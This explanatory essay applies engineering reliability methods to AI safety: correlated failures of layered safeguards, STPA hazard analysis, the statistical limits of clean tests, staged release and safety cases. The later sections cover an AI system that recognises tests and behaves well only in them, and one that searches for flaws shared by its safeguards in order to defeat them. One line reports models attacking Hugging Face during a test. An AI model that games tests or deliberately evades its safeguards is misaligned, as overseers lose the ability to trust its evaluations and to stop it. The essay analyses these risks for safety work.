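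Suppose three safeguards each miss 1 dangerous case in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss the same case 0.01³ of the time, or once in a million. Now suppose the three share a flaw that makes them all miss the same 1 case in 1,000, and their other misses are independent. Each safeguard still misses 1 case in 100 overall, so testing each one separately would give the same results as before.

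| Number of safeguards | Cases missed by all, if independent | Cases missed by all, with the shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or flaw defeats several safeguards at once. If the safeguards share a flaw, the third adds very little protection and the fourth almost none.

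The same problem undermined the idea of making aviation software more reliable by having separate teams write three versions of a program and having the computer go with the majority. Such a system fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. Butler and Finelli calculate the odds for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two or more fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs, or about once in 93 million hours for a program that runs once a second. If the versions don't fail independently, the chance of failure in any given hour could be as high as about 1 in 100.

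John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Extra versions did improve reliability in such experiments, but by much less than multiplying the versions' failure rates would imply.

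Testing cannot rule out a rare flaw shared by different versions of a program. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. That is roughly a thousand times as often as they would fail together if their failures were independent, yet a 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of producing no joint failure.

### Why AI safeguards may share flaws

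Many AI safeguards are themselves AI models. Developers train them on much the same text as the models they check, with similar designs and methods, and both often come from the same company. An input that confuses a model may well confuse its checker too.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar such errors are. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. A model used to grade others overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

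The grading result is the most relevant to safety, because a checker that shares a mistake will approve it. The 60% figure is less direct evidence because it measures how often models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, and because the questions tested knowledge rather than the ability to spot danger.

Using models from three companies doesn't solve the problem either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, while errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If all errors are about the same size, averaging three forecasts with independent errors cuts the variance of the error by 67%, compared with 53% at a correlation of 0.2 and 15% at 0.77.

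Dung and Mai looked for flaws shared by the methods developers use, or might use, to give models the intended goals. They asked which of seven conditions could make each method fail: developers won't accept its drawbacks, capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly, models learn to deceive early in training, AI systems collude, narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, checking work is about as hard as doing it, or good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

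| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI model does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue, and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
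| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change a model's internal signals for concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

The first three methods need the fewest resources, but each of five of the seven conditions could make all three fail. Combining them may therefore add little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only condition under which both clearly fail is good behaviour that doesn't carry over. Dung and Mai call these theoretical judgements exploratory, and at least one is questionable. Their table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but their text says it may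 be prone to both.

A layer can also be missing without anybody noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosure, says the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic's February risk report hadn't considered these platforms, and the company has since changed its rating from that report from "very low" to "low".

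### Analysing the whole system

Testing each filter would not have revealed this gap, because the problem lay where there were no filters. Failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from the ways each part can fail, tends to miss such problems. Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find them. STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control and unsafe interactions, which can occur even if every part works as designed.

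In a paper separate from his work on the incident tracker, Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including people, teams and software, and what feedback they get.
3. For every command in the diagram, ask how it could be unsafe.
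4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

The third stage uses the same four questions every time. For an order to shut down an AI system that runs a hospital's drug pumps, the questions are whether the order could be missing when patients need it, harmful because it cuts off a drug mid-treatment, too late, or in force for too long. A team that thinks of shutdown only as a safeguard could easily overlook the danger of interrupting treatment or leaving the system off too long.

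STPA's best result so far comes from ordinary software. In a pilot at Google, two engineers spent five months of part-time work on an STPA of an existing service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent inside an AI company and concluded that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. No second team analysed the same case with another method, so it is unclear how many more causes STPA finds. Doshi and colleagues used an adapted version of STPA to derive the rules for their calendar agent.

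Some engineers now use AI models to do hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to these tools and finds that they have hazards too, such as emailing a report with unresolved errors.

Even a careful analysis becomes outdated as staff gradually depart from written procedures, because shortcuts save time and nothing bad happens. Williams and Yampolskiy describe this as "practical drift". A good safety record makes it worse by making people complacent. They also describe Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly connected. Extra safeguards can add to the complexity. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges that disagreed added to the operators' confusion.

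### What clean tests can show

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds back to a statistical paper from 1934.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
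| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A developer can run three million short prompts, though a person or an automated grader must also judge each answer. Longer tasks are harder to test. If each task takes an agent a day, three million trials take more than eight years, even with 1,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli calculate that an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for over a million years on average before its first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

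Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion another way. If an observer starts with no idea how reliable a program is and it then runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it survives a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To be confident of a million hours after such a short test, the observer would have to be nearly convinced before it began, and something other than testing would have to justify that belief.

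Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap. In one command and control system, testers had to run the software nearly 12 times as long to improve its average time between failures less than fourfold, because the remaining faults rarely caused failures. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a record of running without failure applies only to the old version. Developers who retrain a model face the same problem on a larger scale.

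A company's track record also provides little evidence. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nobody knew beforehand how good it was, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten models released without a catastrophe, that chance would be 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure on the next one. The real risk may be far lower, but we can't infer that from the record alone.

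Safety tests are still useful for detecting common harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a harm occurs in 1% of answers, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly approving the model under 5%. AdvBench, a common collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, but a clean result on all of them would barely help distinguish a model that does harm once in 1,000 answers from one that does harm once in 2,000. It would multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. For rare and catastrophic harms, Kaur finds that current tests are too small by a factor of about 1,000.

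A test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones can help more than a larger test. Kaur illustrates this with invented percentages for an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, which would lower a 50% chance to 10%. A developer would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to learn as much. To measure the real percentages, researchers would need models they already know to be safe or unsafe, which is one use for models with deliberately planted faults.

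### Releasing in stages

A staged release of a new system, like a drug trial, starts with a few people and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Both need a stopping rule, which states in advance what result will halt the expansion.

Suppose an AI model is released in stages, and the first stage covers 300,000 uses. If the model fails seriously once in 100,000 uses, that stage has a 95% chance of revealing the failure. If it fails once in 100 million uses, the chance is 0.3%, but a billion uses after full release would produce about ten failures. Staged release therefore works well for fairly common failures, and for rarer ones only if the first failure does limited damage.

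A strict stopping rule can also reject systems that are safe enough and pass ones that aren't. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a 100-run exam for robot skills that allowed no safety aborts. Twelve attempts to develop a skill reached the required success rate of 95%, but the safety rule rejected five of them. The researchers retested four borderline cases in 300 new settings. Two rejections were correct, one was probably bad luck, and the fourth was too close for the rule to decide. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% would pass the exam 37% of the time.

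AI companies already stage their releases to some extent. In 2026, Anthropic described a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and linked its release approach to the model's powerful capabilities. In August, it disclosed an even more capable model that it had not released, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) suggests that this model might be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release.

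Keeping a model inside the company limits misuse by outsiders, but the model can still cause harm. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. If a system might act against its developer, the first stage has to begin in training.

Some stopping rules for AI are also becoming less strict. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to a summary of its evaluations titled *Section 2*. A reason for the change is that the newest models reach the top scores on many of the tests behind the thresholds. But a company under commercial pressure can bend an overall judgement more easily than a fixed threshold.

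### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that engineers start the document when development begins and keep revising it until they retire the system.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) separates three arguments a developer might make: that the system is unable to do the harm, that it is able to but safeguards prevent it, or that it is able to but people can trust it not to. The first is the easiest to test, but developers can no longer make it once models become capable enough to do the harm.

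Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for AI cover only the decision to release a finished model, and rest on the developer having looked for problems and found none. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. For AI, such decisions could include changing the training so that a model learns less about weapons. The objection is persuasive because tests that find no problems can show little about rare failures. But it is harder to act on for AI than for engines, because developers often don't know why a model behaves well, while engineers know why a turbine blade holds.

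Anthropic has come closest to publishing real safety cases. In a 2025 pilot report, it set out to describe the level of risk from Claude Opus 4, not to argue that the model was safe. It concluded that the risk of the model acting on its own in ways that lead to catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* reached almost the same conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6.

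METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the second report. It agreed with the conclusion but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it is available only after release, which would be too late for a system whose first serious failure would be final.

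In its later report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed significant risks at that level of capability, but wrote that this standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Such admissions are one of the main benefits of writing a safety case, because they let outsiders check later whether the standard improved.

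### The same practices against a superintelligent system

A superintelligent system could still have ordinary faults, as Stix and colleagues argue, and most of these practices would help against them. It is harder to guard against a system that works against its safeguards and, if it succeeded once, would leave no chance to fix them and try again.

| Practice | Needs the system not to work against it? | Needs repeat trials? | What survives |
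| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inherently safer design | No, if the dangerous ability is truly absent | No | Most of it, at the price of a more limited system |
| Safety margins | Partly, since the system could hide its abilities | Yes, to set their width | Stopping well before the danger |
| Fail-safe states | Yes | Yes, to check that they work | Protection against ordinary faults |
| Layered safeguards | Mostly | Yes, to find shared flaws | A better chance of catching weak or careless attempts |
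| STPA | No | No | A list of the assumptions that have to hold |
| Tests and staged release | Yes | Yes | Evidence about weaker systems |
| Safety cases | Depends on the evidence in them | Depends on the evidence in them | A clear view of what evidence is missing |

Layers lose the most of their usual value. In the earlier example, the shared flaw came up by chance in 1 case in 1,000. A system looking for the flaw could create that case deliberately, so the chance that all three safeguards fail would depend on whether the system could find the flaw, not on that random rate. Layers would still be worth having, because each one is another chance to catch a less capable system.

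Tests lose their statistical meaning for a similar reason. The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and that later cases resemble them. Kaur points out that if a system recognises tests and applies one policy to all of them, that single policy limits the evidence, however many tests the developer runs. Three million clean results might then show only that the policy is to behave well in tests.

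STPA holds up better because people do it on paper, before anything fails. It can show, for instance, that a plan relies on operators being able to tell whether a system has really shut down. But it can't establish whether they will be able to, and the people doing the analysis may not think of everything that a more intelligent system could do.

Inherently safer design works best on a superintelligent system, because even a very intelligent system can't use an ability it doesn't have. But it is hard to confirm that the ability is absent. Nobody can yet inspect a large neural network and confirm that it has no goals, the way an engineer can check that a tank contains no solvent.

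### Whether engineering can suffice

Some argue that layered safety methods and staged release can be enough. They reason that no single method is reliable enough, so developers should combine imperfect ones, watch what happens and improve them. Boaz Barak expects many smaller failures before any final one, which supports this view because each would reveal weaknesses in the layers. Dung and Mai also prefer layers to a search for one perfect method, but they conclude that relying only on today's cheapest methods carries high risk because those methods fail under the same conditions. The case for layers is therefore convincing for systems that people can still stop, but much less convincing for a system that could search for the shared flaws itself.

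Others hold that only strong theory or proof would be enough. Bertolino and Strigini describe the same split in older debates about critical software, between a "statistical" camp that wants evidence from realistic testing or use and a "perfectionist" camp that wants convincing signs that the software has no defects. If a failure must never happen, statistical evidence can't be sufficient, so part of the argument has to come from understanding how the system works.

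Proofs have limits too. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of a product, not to the real product. Proof-checking software has since made the first problem much smaller, but the second remains, and for AI it includes deciding what to prove. Doshi and colleagues could define a leak of private data exactly, but nobody has defined "does no serious harm" as exactly. Dung and Mai warn that if the definition is too narrow, a system could meet it perfectly and still cause a catastrophe.

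The most cautious position is that nobody should build a superintelligent system until they can show that it is safe. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker come close to this position because they think zero failures is necessary but unattainable. Taken literally, a standard of zero failures would rule out such a system forever, because no engineer has ever shown that a machine will never fail.

The position is more reasonable with a numerical limit, like those regulators set for aircraft. The limit would have to cover the whole period of use, because a one-in-a-million chance of an unrecoverable failure each day adds up to about 1 in 28 over a century. Butler and Finelli showed that tests can't confirm rates that low even for a flight computer, and a superintelligent system might also hide its faults. Evidence that a system meets the limit would therefore have to come mainly from its design, and developers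 don't understand the design of today's neural networks well enough to provide that evidence.
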